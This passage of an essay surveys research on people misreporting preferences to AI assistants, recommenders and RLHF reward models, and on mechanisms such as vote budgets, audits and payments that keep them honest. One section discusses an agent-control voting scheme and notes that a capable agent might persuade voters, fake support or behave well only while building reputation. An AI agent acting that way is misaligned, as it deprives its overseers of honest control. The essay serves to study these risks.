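Residents would soon find other tactics. In December they would use up whatever claims they had left, as Casella's members do at their last meeting. A resident who can see that the others have run out could save claims for weeks when nobody else can make one, so it may be better to keep the balances private. Somebody could also propose another peanut-tasting evening just to make Ana use a strong claim to stop it. Friends could trade claims, and a newcomer with two accounts would have 26 claims.

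The most troubling case is someone who really does have a terrible year. If Chloe falls ill in February and needs the room quiet for months, she will run out of claims just as Ana did, and the assistant will treat them alike. It could let people carry claims over from good years, or grant extra ones on proof of need, though people might then exaggerate their need. Borrowing from next year would also help Chloe, but Casella avoided borrowing because members who run out of votes could cause trouble.

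A budget suits frequent, low-stakes choices better than a decision that comes once in a lifetime, when people have no reason to save anything.

### Sharing out a limited supply

Some assistants will divide a resource instead of choosing one option for everybody. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and relied on health facilities to report their own needs. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies this kind of problem. A planner visits people one after another, announces a rule to each, hears how much they say they need and gives them part of the remaining stock. The planner can't charge them and wants to meet a fair share of each person's need.

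Rules that give people no reason to lie again amount to menus, in which the planner fixes a set of possible amounts and gives each person the one they would like best. The simplest is a *cap*, under which people get whatever they ask for up to a limit. Someone who needs more than the limit gains nothing by exaggerating, and someone who needs less would get a surplus that takes money or effort to store or throw away.

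Menus can also have gaps. Suppose the only amounts are 2 boxes and 6, and each unwanted box hurts a person as much as each wanted box helps. People who need fewer than 4 boxes then get 2, and people who need more than 4 get 6. Salamat and colleagues prove that, with two people, a cap is the planner's best honest rule when surplus does little enough harm. When surplus does more harm, a menu with a gap can do better. In one of their examples, it raises the planner's score from about 0.35 to 0.37.

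They also ran 1,440 simulated scenarios with three people, in which the planner assumed that everyone was honest but each person reported whatever served them best. The damage was greatest at intermediate levels of scarcity. The gap between the planner's expected and actual results averaged 36.4% when the stock was 40% of expected need, and 34.0% when it was 60%. When supplies are very short, a sensible rule gives little even to people who claim a lot, so exaggerating gains them little. When supplies are plentiful, everyone gets enough anyway. At intermediate levels, the planner has enough stock to give more to people who claim more, but not enough to meet every claim in full.

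The best honest rule recovered only part of the loss. When surplus carried only a small penalty, the average gain over the naive rule was about 12% if needs were fairly predictable and about 8% if they varied a lot. These figures assume that everyone exaggerates whenever it benefits them, so the losses would probably be smaller among people who are mostly honest. The method also depends on people not wanting too much of the resource; if the assistant were dividing money, everyone would ask for the cap.

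### Paying to run or stop an AI agent

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a budget of this general kind for controlling AI agents. People affected by an agent would receive a special currency and spend it on either authorising or halting the agent. If the authorising side won by a large enough margin, the agent would get a limited amount of computing power for the next period, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support could raise. Chips that run only with a valid licence would enforce the limit.

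For each side, the system adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters score (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 36, so the agent runs, even though the objector contributed more than the supporters' combined 20.

Chandra and colleagues present this as broad support beating wealth, but it can also let many weak preferences beat a stronger one. In their main theorem, people are prepared to contribute up to what the decision is worth to them. If the contributions in the example reflect what people really have at stake, the supporters gain 20 points from running the agent and the objector loses 36. Quadratic voting would have stopped it, because people there spend in proportion to the square of their stake, so taking the square root gives votes in proportion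 to the stake. Here the root is taken of the stake itself, which shrinks strong preferences relative to weak ones. That protects the group from somebody who is only pretending to have a lot at stake, but it also overrides somebody who really does.

The system also relies on someone else to verify identities. If the objector split the 36 across three accounts, the halting side's score would rise to 108 and exceed the supporters' 100.

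Chandra and colleagues propose the scheme for AI agents with a definable community, reversible effects and checkable results, such as one that allocates a city's electricity or manages a shared laboratory. They exclude personal assistants, which serve a single person, as well as general-purpose chatbots and weapons.

They think the main unsolved problem is that the agent could influence the people who vote on it. A capable agent might persuade them, fake grassroots support or behave well only while it is building a reputation. Every supporter could then report their preferences honestly, and give something up to do so, even though the agent had shaped those preferences.

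## Inferring wants from behaviour and checking claims

An assistant needs payments or vote budgets only if it has to take people's word for what they want. A capable AI might observe their behaviour instead. If Ana drums every night and Chloe is always in the library, it can infer what they want on Saturday without relying on what they tell it. But people who know that the assistant is watching can change their behaviour to influence its conclusions, just as they can change what they tell it.

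### Learning from several people at once

Researchers often model an AI that learns by watching as a player in an *assistance game*. In this game, a person knows what they want and a robot doesn't, but both do well only when the person gets it. The person therefore has an incentive to teach the robot accurately.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch, Russell and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several people. Each person first shows what they like by acting in front of the robot, which then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Since each person still cares only about their own reward, they may now gain by misleading the robot.

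Gibbard's theorem about rules that use chance applies to demonstrations as well as votes. To ensure that no one gains by misrepresenting what they want, the robot must therefore use one of the unattractive rules the theorem allows, such as random dictatorship.

One common way to learn from demonstrations is especially easy to exploit. A robot using this method assumes that people act roughly in their own interests, pools all the demonstrations, and looks for the single set of preferences that best explains them. Fickinger and colleagues show that the robot then matches the average of what people did. For example, if the demonstrators spent an average of a third of their time near the window, the robot will also spend a third of its time there.

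This has the same problem as averaged ratings. Suppose the assistant learns how warm to keep the shared room by letting each resident set the heating for an evening and averaging their settings. Ana and Ben like 20 degrees and Chloe likes 23, so honest settings average 21. If Chloe sets the heating to 29, the average is 23, which is what she wants. The same formula as before gives her best setting.

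Real demonstrations involve many features at once, and the rules of the environment can prevent a person from producing the combination that the formula gives. Fickinger and colleagues show that working out the best false demonstration is still feasible. Their method first calculates how often the person should be in each situation and take each action there, within those rules, to bring the pooled average as close as possible to what the person wants. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The solution then gives the person a course of action to follow.

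They tested the method in a small grid world with two demonstrators. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) varied how much the two disagreed. A demonstrator who liked two features of the grid did best by acting honestly if the other demonstrator liked one of those features, but by giving a misleading demonstration if the other cared only about a third feature.

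Fickinger and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. Tay learned to converse from Twitter users in 2016, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending extreme messages and partly by sending many of them.

### Making demonstrations matter

Chloe's trick has a drawback, which is that she has to sit in a room at 29 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues base their remedy on costs of this kind. They assume that person i chooses a demonstration d to maximise

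β × Rᵢ(d) + the expected value of Rᵢ(what the robot then does),

where Rᵢ is the person's reward and β is how much the direct consequences of the demonstration matter to them, compared with the robot's later behaviour. If β is zero, acting is as cheap as talking. They call a situation "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions.

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, they prove that everyone does best by demonstrating honestly once β is greater than M, whatever rule the robot uses. For a single choice, this is because a false demonstration loses the person at least one point, which counts β times, and can gain them at most M from the robot. For a longer demonstration, M has to be the most that the whole sequence could be worth, not just one step. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, β must be greater than M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best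 option and a worse one. People who are nearly indifferent between their best option and another can therefore make the required β very large.

A smaller β can still help. Suppose each resident gets some evenings alone in the room, and the assistant counts whatever they do there as a vote. It breaks ties in favour of the rehearsal, as in the earlier example. If everyone is honest, the vote is a three-way tie and Chloe gets a rehearsal, worth 0 to her. If she watches films on her own evenings instead of studying, the film wins, which is worth 3 to her, but she loses 2 points for each evening she pretends. If she has one evening alone for every shared one, she gains 3 and loses 2, so she pretends. If she has two, she would lose 4, so she studies.

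Fickinger and colleagues calculate how much this helps in general when three people vote on three options and a draw settles ties. They scale each person's utilities to add up to 1. Someone can gain by a false vote only if the other two back different options, neither of them the person's favourite. An honest vote then leads to a draw worth 1/3, while voting for their second choice makes it win. So if voting costs nothing, anyone who values their second choice at more than 1/3 can gain, and this describes a third of all possible utilities. At β = 1, the gain also has to exceed the difference between their first and second choices, and the share falls to a ninth. For any β, the same geometry gives

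share = 1 / (3 × (1 + 2β)),

so at β = 10 only one in 63 could gain.

Honest demonstrations don't guarantee a good decision. When Chloe studies on her own evenings, the band gets Saturday, and the group would have been better off if she had pretended. A demonstration shows little beyond a person's favourite option. In Fickinger and colleagues' example, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total value, but neither person would ever demonstrate it.

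They suggest letting people take turns and rewarding each person only for actions they haven't already chosen. People care more about rewards they get sooner, so they work down their list from the top and reveal their full ranking. The robot then picks an option at random, usually with better odds for options people ranked highly. This guarantees a minimum fraction of the best possible welfare, though the fraction shrinks as the number of options grows. In the shared room, it would give an expected welfare of about 8.7, hardly better than drawing lots.

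### When acting is cheap

How well the remedy works depends on how long the robot acts after it finishes learning. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on the demonstration rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If the assistant watches Chloe for two evenings and then applies what it learned to 50 Saturdays, she loses 4 points by pretending and gains 150. Honesty would serve her better only if the assistant watched her for more than 75 evenings. Likewise, someone who skips lunch to look hungry loses one lunch but gets a larger share of the food all year. In the grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100.

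Many of the reports that AI systems learn from, such as ratings of answers that somebody else will read, have even smaller consequences for the person who makes them. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been fine if it had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist message could get the sender into trouble. But people behave differently at work, so a chatbot trained that way might learn more about workplace norms than about what people want.

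Making a sacrifice to demonstrate a preference also doesn't show whose feelings are stronger, because Ana would spend the same evenings in the room if she felt everything ten times as strongly.

### Acting more distinctive than you are

People can have a reason to misrepresent their preferences even when a system serves only their interests. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) studies a platform designed to show each user what they like. It shows new users a mixture of videos, records what they choose, and then picks one type of video for each user.

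In the main example, a majority and a minority each have their own type of video, and both groups also enjoy mainstream videos. Everyone likes 90% of the mainstream videos, and minority users also like 90% of their own group's videos and none of the majority's. If the future matters twice as much as the trial period, minority users do best to watch every minority video they come across, including those they dislike, and no mainstream videos. A minority user who happened to come across few minority videos and watched a mainstream one might be classified with the majority. Majority users just watch what they like.

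This hurts the group that does it. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others in their group behaved naturally, because pretending makes the group's tastes look narrower than they are. In the example, if the platform recommended mainstream videos to everyone, all users would like 90% of what they saw and have no reason to pretend.

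Pretending isn't always harmful. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which a user avoids clicking on a few unusual comedy videos they would enjoy, because the clicks would mislead the platform about their tastes. The user is correcting for a crude algorithm, and both the user and the platform end up better off.

People also mislead algorithms without meaning to. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who spend a long time on tempting material that they don't value much. The algorithm wants their time, so it offers more of the same. A user can correct it by refusing the tempting material, but must give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. If other users pull the algorithm towards the tempting material, this is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than

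b / (b − a)

steps ahead, where b is the value of the better material and a the value of the tempting material. With values of 5 and 4, that means more than 5 steps. With 5 and 4.9, it means more than 50.

Shirali finds that a slightly annoying button for "I don't want this" can help. If the tempting material holds the user's attention twice as long and pressing the button loses the user half a point, the first threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The user can then object without refusing the material completely. An impartial aggregator could use such a button too, but if it combined many people's complaints, the button would have to be annoying enough to stop them pressing it constantly.

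According to the 2023 paper *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, most users of recommender systems are unlikely to act strategically, and any strategic behaviour will probably be limited, partly because people have little ability to plan it.

### Checking the claims that matter

An assistant could let people make claims and check some of them, instead of inferring everything from behaviour. This works best for facts. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) distinguishes "hard facts", which an outsider could establish with some effort or expense, from private preferences, which a decision-maker can learn only by giving people a reason to reveal them.

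"Costly Verification in Collective Decisions" derives the best way to choose between a proposal and the status quo when checking claims is expensive and payments aren't possible. People can cast a simple yes or no vote, which counts for a standard amount, or make a specific claim about how much is at stake. A specific claim counts for more, but the cost of checking it is subtracted from its weight. The decision-maker checks a claim only if it changes the result.

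For example, suppose two residents vote for weekly rehearsals, and a plain vote counts for 2 points. Chloe says she has a medical condition that raises the harm of the noise to 6 points. The assistant subtracts 1 point for the burden of checking, so her claim counts as 5 and the proposal loses by 5 to 4. With a plain no from Chloe, it would have passed by 4 to 2. Because her claim changes the result, the assistant asks for a doctor's letter, and if she made the condition up, the rehearsals go ahead. If four residents had voted for the rehearsals, the proposal would have passed by 8 to 5 even with her claim, and the assistant would not have needed medical evidence.

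Random checks can also deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false claim gains somebody g points, but if the assistant catches them, they lose the gain and a further F points. Lying brings no expected gain if the chance of a check is at least g/(g + F). For a lie worth 5 points and a penalty of 20, that means checking at least one time in five. Larger claims are usually more tempting to fake, so it makes sense to check them more often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses a planner who sets a separate chance of an audit for each possible claim and weighs the cost of the audits against the harm from lying.

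Fewer checks are needed when decisions are repeated. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner who gives one item to one of K people in each of T rounds, as a food bank might with donations. The planner can't charge anyone or take an item back, and doesn't know in advance what people tend to want. It can audit the recipient afterwards to learn what the item was worth to them, but can punish a liar only through its decisions in later rounds.

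The total welfare their rule loses depends on the number of people but doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The expected number of audits grows at most in proportion to K³ × log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T, so audits become very rare. Dai and colleagues extend the result to audits that are noisy or that people can partly distort. But an audit still has to give evidence about a person's utility, on a scale the planner can compare between people. A food bank can find out whether a family ate the food, but it is harder to see how an audit would reveal that Ana got 6 points from a rehearsal.

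They also warn against using old records to learn what people usually want, because if people had a reason to lie when the planner collected the records, the records contain those lies.

### Limits on how far a lie can go

*Partial verification* means that people can make only some false claims, and which ones they can make depends on the truth. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* gives the example of a worker who can pretend to be slower than they are but not faster, because nobody can fake finishing a job early. The 2014 paper distinguishes this from *probabilistic verification*, which catches each lie with a certain probability.

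*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) explains that partial verification can replace payments as a way to keep people honest. If an assistant gives a single item to whoever values it most, and nobody can claim to value it more than they do, then nobody gains by lying. They could still claim to value it less, but this could only lose them the item.

The same check would fail in the shared room, because Chloe could still win by scoring the film 0. The assistant would also have to stop her from understating rival options.

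The assistant might check claims by rejecting any score that looks too far from the truth. If it can detect only errors of more than 2 points, Chloe can score quiet study 7 and the film 1, and quiet study wins by 11 to 9. If it can detect errors of 1 point or more, she can't overturn the film's lead of 2, but a smaller lie would be enough in a closer contest. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) describes cases in which people can gain from very small lies, so the expected number of checks must grow at least in proportion to the number of people.

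### What proof costs honest people

Checks can also discourage people from making true claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies the division of an estate too small to pay everyone what they are owed. Each claimant pays a cost per pound to support the true part of their claim, and at least as much per pound to support any false part. Claimants will report exactly what they are owed if proving a true pound never costs more than it adds to their payout, and faking a pound always costs at least as much as it adds.

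Whether any such costs exist depends on how the court divides the money. Suppose the estate is £100, Dan is owed £100 and Eve is owed £50. A rule from the Talmud gives Dan the £50 that Eve doesn't claim and splits the other £50, which they both claim, equally. Dan gets £75 and Eve gets £25. If Eve claims £60 instead, she gets £30. Each extra pound claimed brings in 50p, so people have no reason to lie under this rule as long as it costs them at most 50p to prove each pound they are owed and at least 50p to fake each pound they aren't.

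Under proportional division, the usual rule in practice, claiming an extra pound may bring in almost a pound or almost nothing, depending on the other claims. Zumer and colleagues show that this rule can guarantee honesty only if honest proof is free. They also find that honesty is harder to guarantee with more claimants. With ten, even the best rule can do so only if proof costs honest people no more than 10p in the pound and liars at least 90p.

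An assistant that demands documents for every request may deter people who have good claims but little time. Getting a doctor's letter may be harder for a seriously ill resident than forging one would be for a healthy resident. Even if the checks work perfectly and nobody lies, people still have to spend time and effort proving their claims.

### Keeping up an act

A long record of someone's behaviour could make separate proof of what they want unnecessary, since it is harder to pretend for a year than for an evening. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares what a person loses by such pretence with what they gain.

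In their model, a government offers each traveller a subsidy for choosing greener transport, and offers more to those who seem to need more persuading. A keen cyclist might pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy for cycling. Saying so would be enough if the government believed whatever people declared, but if it learns only from their journeys, the cyclist has to drive on some trips they would rather have cycled.

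The gain in round t is at most

R × √((t − 1) × D / 2),

where R is the difference to the pretender between the largest subsidy and the smallest, and D measures how clearly a single journey can distinguish the pretender's true type from the false one. At first the government has no record, so pretending gains nothing. As the record grows, the possible gain rises too, though more and more slowly. If pretending costs at least half of R in every round and D is 0.1, it can't pay for at least the first five rounds. After that, the formula no longer rules it out.

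People also gain less from pretending if the types are hard to tell apart. So a government that is slow to work out a person's type will personalise its subsidies less accurately, but will also give people less reason to pretend.

Araldo and colleagues then simulated travellers using data about real journeys in London. The three types of traveller preferred cycling, public transport and driving, and the best subsidies for them were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. Pretending to be another type left travellers worse off when the government learned their type from their behaviour, but better off when it immediately believed the type they declared.

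This is good evidence that long records can deter people when the rewards are small and the pretence is a nuisance. It is weaker evidence about large rewards, because the possible gain grows with R. The model also assumes that a pretender picks one false type and sticks to it. A real person might pretend until the subsidy rose, stop for a few weeks, and start again when it fell. Araldo and colleagues cite a study that found that people worked less to qualify for a benefit meant for the underemployed.

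### Living for the record

That last example shows what can happen when an assistant relies on behaviour. People changed their working hours instead of lying about them, so the government had accurate information, but people also did less work.

The more of people's behaviour an assistant observes, the more of it they have reason to change to influence the assistant. Chloe can watch films at home without weakening her case for quiet study if the assistant sees only what she does in the shared room, but she may give them up if it can also see what she watches on television. Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they deliberately shape what the app shows them. Some hid real interests from it, and one wanted a private mode to search for things they liked without affecting their feed.

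Not telling people what counts wouldn't solve this, because they would guess. In a music-player experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that listeners' behaviour depended on what they believed about the algorithm. A wrong guess could lead someone to give up something they enjoyed for no benefit.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that a platform should promise to ignore certain behaviour, such as watching mainstream videos. Users could then enjoy those videos without worrying about being misclassified. The platform would collect less information, but what it did collect could be more accurate. The promise works only if users believe it, and a company that profits from knowing more about them may find it difficult to convince them.

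For the shared room, the case for constant monitoring is weak. The assistant might learn when Chloe has exams or how often the band really practises, but she and Ana could show it a timetable instead. If it checks a specific claim when doing so would change the decision, as Erlanson and Kleiner recommend, it can get most of the useful facts without monitoring people's other evenings.

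## Exaggerated feedback in the training of shared models

A company that trains a chatbot can't ask every rater for evidence such as a timetable or a doctor's letter. Usually it has only the rater's choice between two answers to the same question, which doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. Raters can still exaggerate by lying about which answer they prefer, or by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

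### How clicks become one reward

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer one score, whoever is rating it. If answer a has the score u(a) and answer b has the score u(b), the model predicts that a rater will pick a with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Raters pick each answer half the time when the two scores are equal. They pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point, and 95% of the time when it leads by 3 points.

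Developers fit these scores to all raters' clicks at once, even if the raters want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with plenty of data covering every pair of answers equally, the scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a scoring system that Borda intended only for honest men. An answer's Borda count is the share of its comparisons that it wins, across all rivals and raters.

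Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal scheme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it costs 80% of users 1 point each and gains the other 20% 20 points each. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80% of the clicks go against the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, however many it collects. (The Borda count does match that ranking if raters' differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer.)

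The claim that people have an incentive to lie comes from voting theory rather than from an experiment, but the shared room example shows how the incentive works. Each of the three options appears in six comparisons, two per resident. The film wins 4, quiet study 3 and the rehearsal 2. If Chloe falsely ranks the film last, every option wins 3 and a random draw breaks the tie, which is worth less to her than getting the film.

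With a peanut-tasting evening that nobody wants added to the options, the film wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and quiet study wins 6. If Chloe claims that she would rather taste peanuts or listen to the band than watch the film, the film drops to 5 and quiet study comes first. The added option gives her one more comparison in which to vote against the film. A chatbot rater could do the same by rating gibberish above a good answer they disagree with, though a developer who checked for such choices would probably notice.

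Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which shows where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range. However, the range can't show whether the disagreement is honest, and scoring by the bottom of the range might let a small group of strategic raters get an answer rejected by always voting against it.

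### Pretending to be certain

The formula for clicks treats inconsistency as a sign of weak preference. Someone who mildly prefers short answers might pick the shorter one 73% of the time. If they make themselves pick it 95% of the time, the inferred preference is three times as strong.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggeration benefits labellers in their model of pooled training. A labeller does better by acting as if their preferences were twice as strong as they are, better still at three times, and so on without limit. As the exaggeration grows, the labeller comes closer to picking their preferred answer every time. If everybody already does this, however slight the preference, nobody can exaggerate any further, and the training becomes strategyproof.

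This result differs from the Borda one, where Chloe gained by lying even though all her neighbours were perfectly consistent, because the two systems use the scores differently. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the chatbot varies its answers roughly in proportion to how often labellers picked each one, so a false pick only makes it give the labeller's less preferred answer a little more often. In the Borda case, the system chooses the one option with the highest score, so Chloe's answers about peanuts can decide whether the film beats quiet study. Real training falls somewhere in between, because it pushes a model towards high-scoring answers but usually leaves some randomness.

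### How much damage one labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want to influence the finished model. It describes each answer by a list of features and each labeller by the weight they put on each feature. An answer's value to a labeller is the sum of its features, weighted this way. Each labeller receives a fixed set of comparisons and can respond honestly or as if they had different weights. The algorithm estimates everybody's weights and looks for the behaviour with the highest average welfare.

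Their simplest example has two labellers and two features, such as detail and warmth. One labeller values only detail and the other only warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and each of them gets 0.5. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A seems worthless to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeller then gets 0.75 and the other gets nothing. Chloe did much the same when she scored the film 0.

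MaxMin-RLHF, another published method, is designed to maximise the benefit to whichever labeller is worst off, but the same lie works against it. Suppose the second labeller values detail and warmth at half a point per unit each. A is then worth 0.5 to both labellers, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second, so the method should pick A. If the first labeller feigns a dislike of warmth, A seems to be worth nothing to them, and the method picks B instead.

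Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one labeller can do almost unlimited damage. Their proof works roughly like this. Ten labellers care only about accuracy, and each would get 1 point from an accurate answer. An eleventh would get 0.1 points from any mention of their home town. The chatbot can give either an accurate answer or an inaccurate one that mentions the town and happens to rhyme. Nobody cares about rhyme, but the eleventh labeller claims to care about it slightly more than the other ten together care about accuracy. The chatbot therefore gives the rhyming answer, which gains the eleventh labeller 0.1 points and loses the others a total of 10.

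This works only because the algorithm lets one person's claim be as strong as everyone else's combined. If it first rescaled every labeller's weights to the same overall size, accuracy would win by about ten to one. Rescaling wouldn't stop the lie about warmth, though, because B would still beat A by 0.53 to 0.5.

Making the training fully strategyproof can greatly reduce welfare in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn the labelling problem into a vote and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. They conclude that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The bad cases resemble the example of the thousand people with different favourites and the same second choice. The bound doesn't show how often such cases arise, and it doesn't apply if the designer can rule them out.

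### Taking the median of what labellers want

Kleine Buening and colleagues do rule them out, which lets them use the median of labellers' weights instead of the average, so one extreme claim has little effect on the result.

Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeller's weights separately from that person's comparisons. Since the estimates are uncertain, it draws a region around each one that should contain the weights the labeller reported. For every combination of weights from those regions, it takes the median weight of each feature across labellers. It then scores each way the chatbot could behave by the set of medians least favourable to it, and picks the behaviour with the highest score.

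The main assumption is that the chatbot can vary every feature independently. It can then push a feature as high as possible if the median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so each feature becomes a separate vote between more and less. Someone who wants more caution can only vote for more, and reporting a larger weight has no further effect. If the algorithm knew exactly what weights people were reporting, they would always do best by reporting honestly.

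This assumption is demanding, because a chatbot can't be both as brief and as detailed as possible in the same answer. In the example of the two labellers, getting more detail meant giving up warmth, and the labeller who lied exploited this trade-off.

With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so honesty is only approximately best. The most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to

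κ × √(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons tell the algorithm little about some of the ways the chatbot might behave. If κ stays the same, four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

The welfare that the algorithm loses is at most proportional to

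√(d/k) + c × k × √(d/n),

where c measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The second term makes large groups expensive. To stop it growing when the number of labellers doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many in total. The developer must also keep track of who made each comparison, whereas ordinary pooling ignores this.

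If opinions are symmetrical around the average, the median approaches the average as more labellers join, and the first term shrinks as it is supposed to. This isn't true in general. In the Pell Grant example, users gain 3.2 points from the information on average but the median user loses 1, so a median would leave the grant out even with a million more users in the same proportions. The algorithm's guarantee of approaching the best outcome therefore fails when a minority cares much more than everybody else, which is when intensity matters most.

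### Counting only the direction of each vote

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar remedy by describing a model through its effects on people. They consider a chatbot that repeatedly chooses between two answers. For each choice, they subtract one half from the chatbot's probability of picking the first answer, then multiply the result by the difference between the answers' features. They average these products over all the questions the chatbot will face and call the resulting list of numbers, one per feature, its *impact*. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. The set of possible impacts is convex with flat sides, so finding the best one is a standard optimisation problem.

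In this *impact space*, welfare is a sum over questions. The designer can therefore ask people which answer to each question they prefer, ignore how strongly they prefer it, and combine the votes by any rule under which a vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Each vote affects only its own question, so a false vote can never help the person who casts it.

One such rule gives each answer as often as people prefer it. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the chatbot gives it 70% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as random dictatorship, and one trained model can do it without drawing lots among people. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare the rule would lose compared with the best possible model on four sets of real choices.

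| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Welfare here is the improvement over choosing between the two answers at random. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who prefer each answer, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%. The loss is larger when opinion is more evenly split, because the chatbot then gives the less popular answer more often.

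These losses are far smaller than the worst case, but 41.8% is still a large loss to accept in exchange for honesty. Other rules of this kind, such as a majority vote on each question, might do better. The data are also limited, since the figures for food donations come from only 19 people, compared with 2,387 for chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they choose, so the welfare figures assume that people who choose more consistently care more.

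In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, if all labellers feign complete certainty and each supplies an equal share of the labels, ordinary pooled training approaches the same outcome as random dictatorship. The labellers would then lose the welfare shown in the table without their labels becoming any more honest.

### Charging groups for their influence

A developer that wants to take account of how strongly people hold their preferences can charge for reported intensity, as Sun and colleagues propose for a provider that trains one model for several groups. Without payments, the groups gain by polarising their reports, even though the provider scales each group's values so that the highest is 1 or they add up to 1.

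Suppose that a heart clinic and a children's clinic of equal size share a model that starts out giving three answers equally often.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart clinic | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Children's clinic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

With the most common penalty for moving away from the original model, set to a strength of 1, training multiplies each answer's probability by e to the power of its total value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If both clinics are honest, the model gives the three answers 34%, 31% and 34% of the time, for an average value of 0.634 to each clinic.

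If the heart clinic claims that answer 3 is worth 0 instead of 0.3, the probabilities become 38%, 34% and 28%. The model is now worth 0.667 to the heart clinic and 0.599 to the children's clinic. Normalisation doesn't detect the lie, because the heart clinic's highest value is still 1. If the rule fixed the total of the values instead, the clinic could add to answer 1 whatever it took from answer 3. A group whose least favourite answer is already worth 0 can't exaggerate in this way, but it can usually gain by changing its other values.

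The remedy is again to charge each group for the loss it causes the others, as VCG does. Sun and colleagues subtract the training penalty from the others' total value before calculating that loss. In the example, the heart clinic pays 0.041 if it is honest and 0.084 if it lies. Lying gains it 0.033 in value but raises its payment by 0.042, so it does better to be honest. The same payment stops groups from claiming to have more members than they do. Sun and colleagues prove that for a wide class of training rules, any other payment that guarantees honesty can differ from this one only by an amount that a group's own report doesn't affect.

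Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one task, a group that wanted harmless answers shared an assistant with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups disagreed about whether summaries of Reddit posts should score better on faithfulness or on general quality. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computing power, they trained a model for each goal, blended the two models in different proportions and used the training rule to choose among the blends.

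Sun and colleagues tried two ways of misreporting. A group could exaggerate its size, or it could subtract some of the other group's preferences from its own, for example by reporting twice its own values minus the other group's. Both tactics could get a group a model it liked better. Once the researchers added the payments, no misreport in any of the tests left a group better off than honesty.

A further simulation shows how much exaggeration can matter. Four members cared about helpfulness, five about harmlessness and three about humour, and the helpfulness group exaggerated its size.

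| Size claimed by the first group | 4 (true) | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value it got from the model | 1.05 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| Value after payment | 0.43 | −1.83 | −2.51 |
| Welfare of all three groups | 6.94 | 4.68 | 4.00 |

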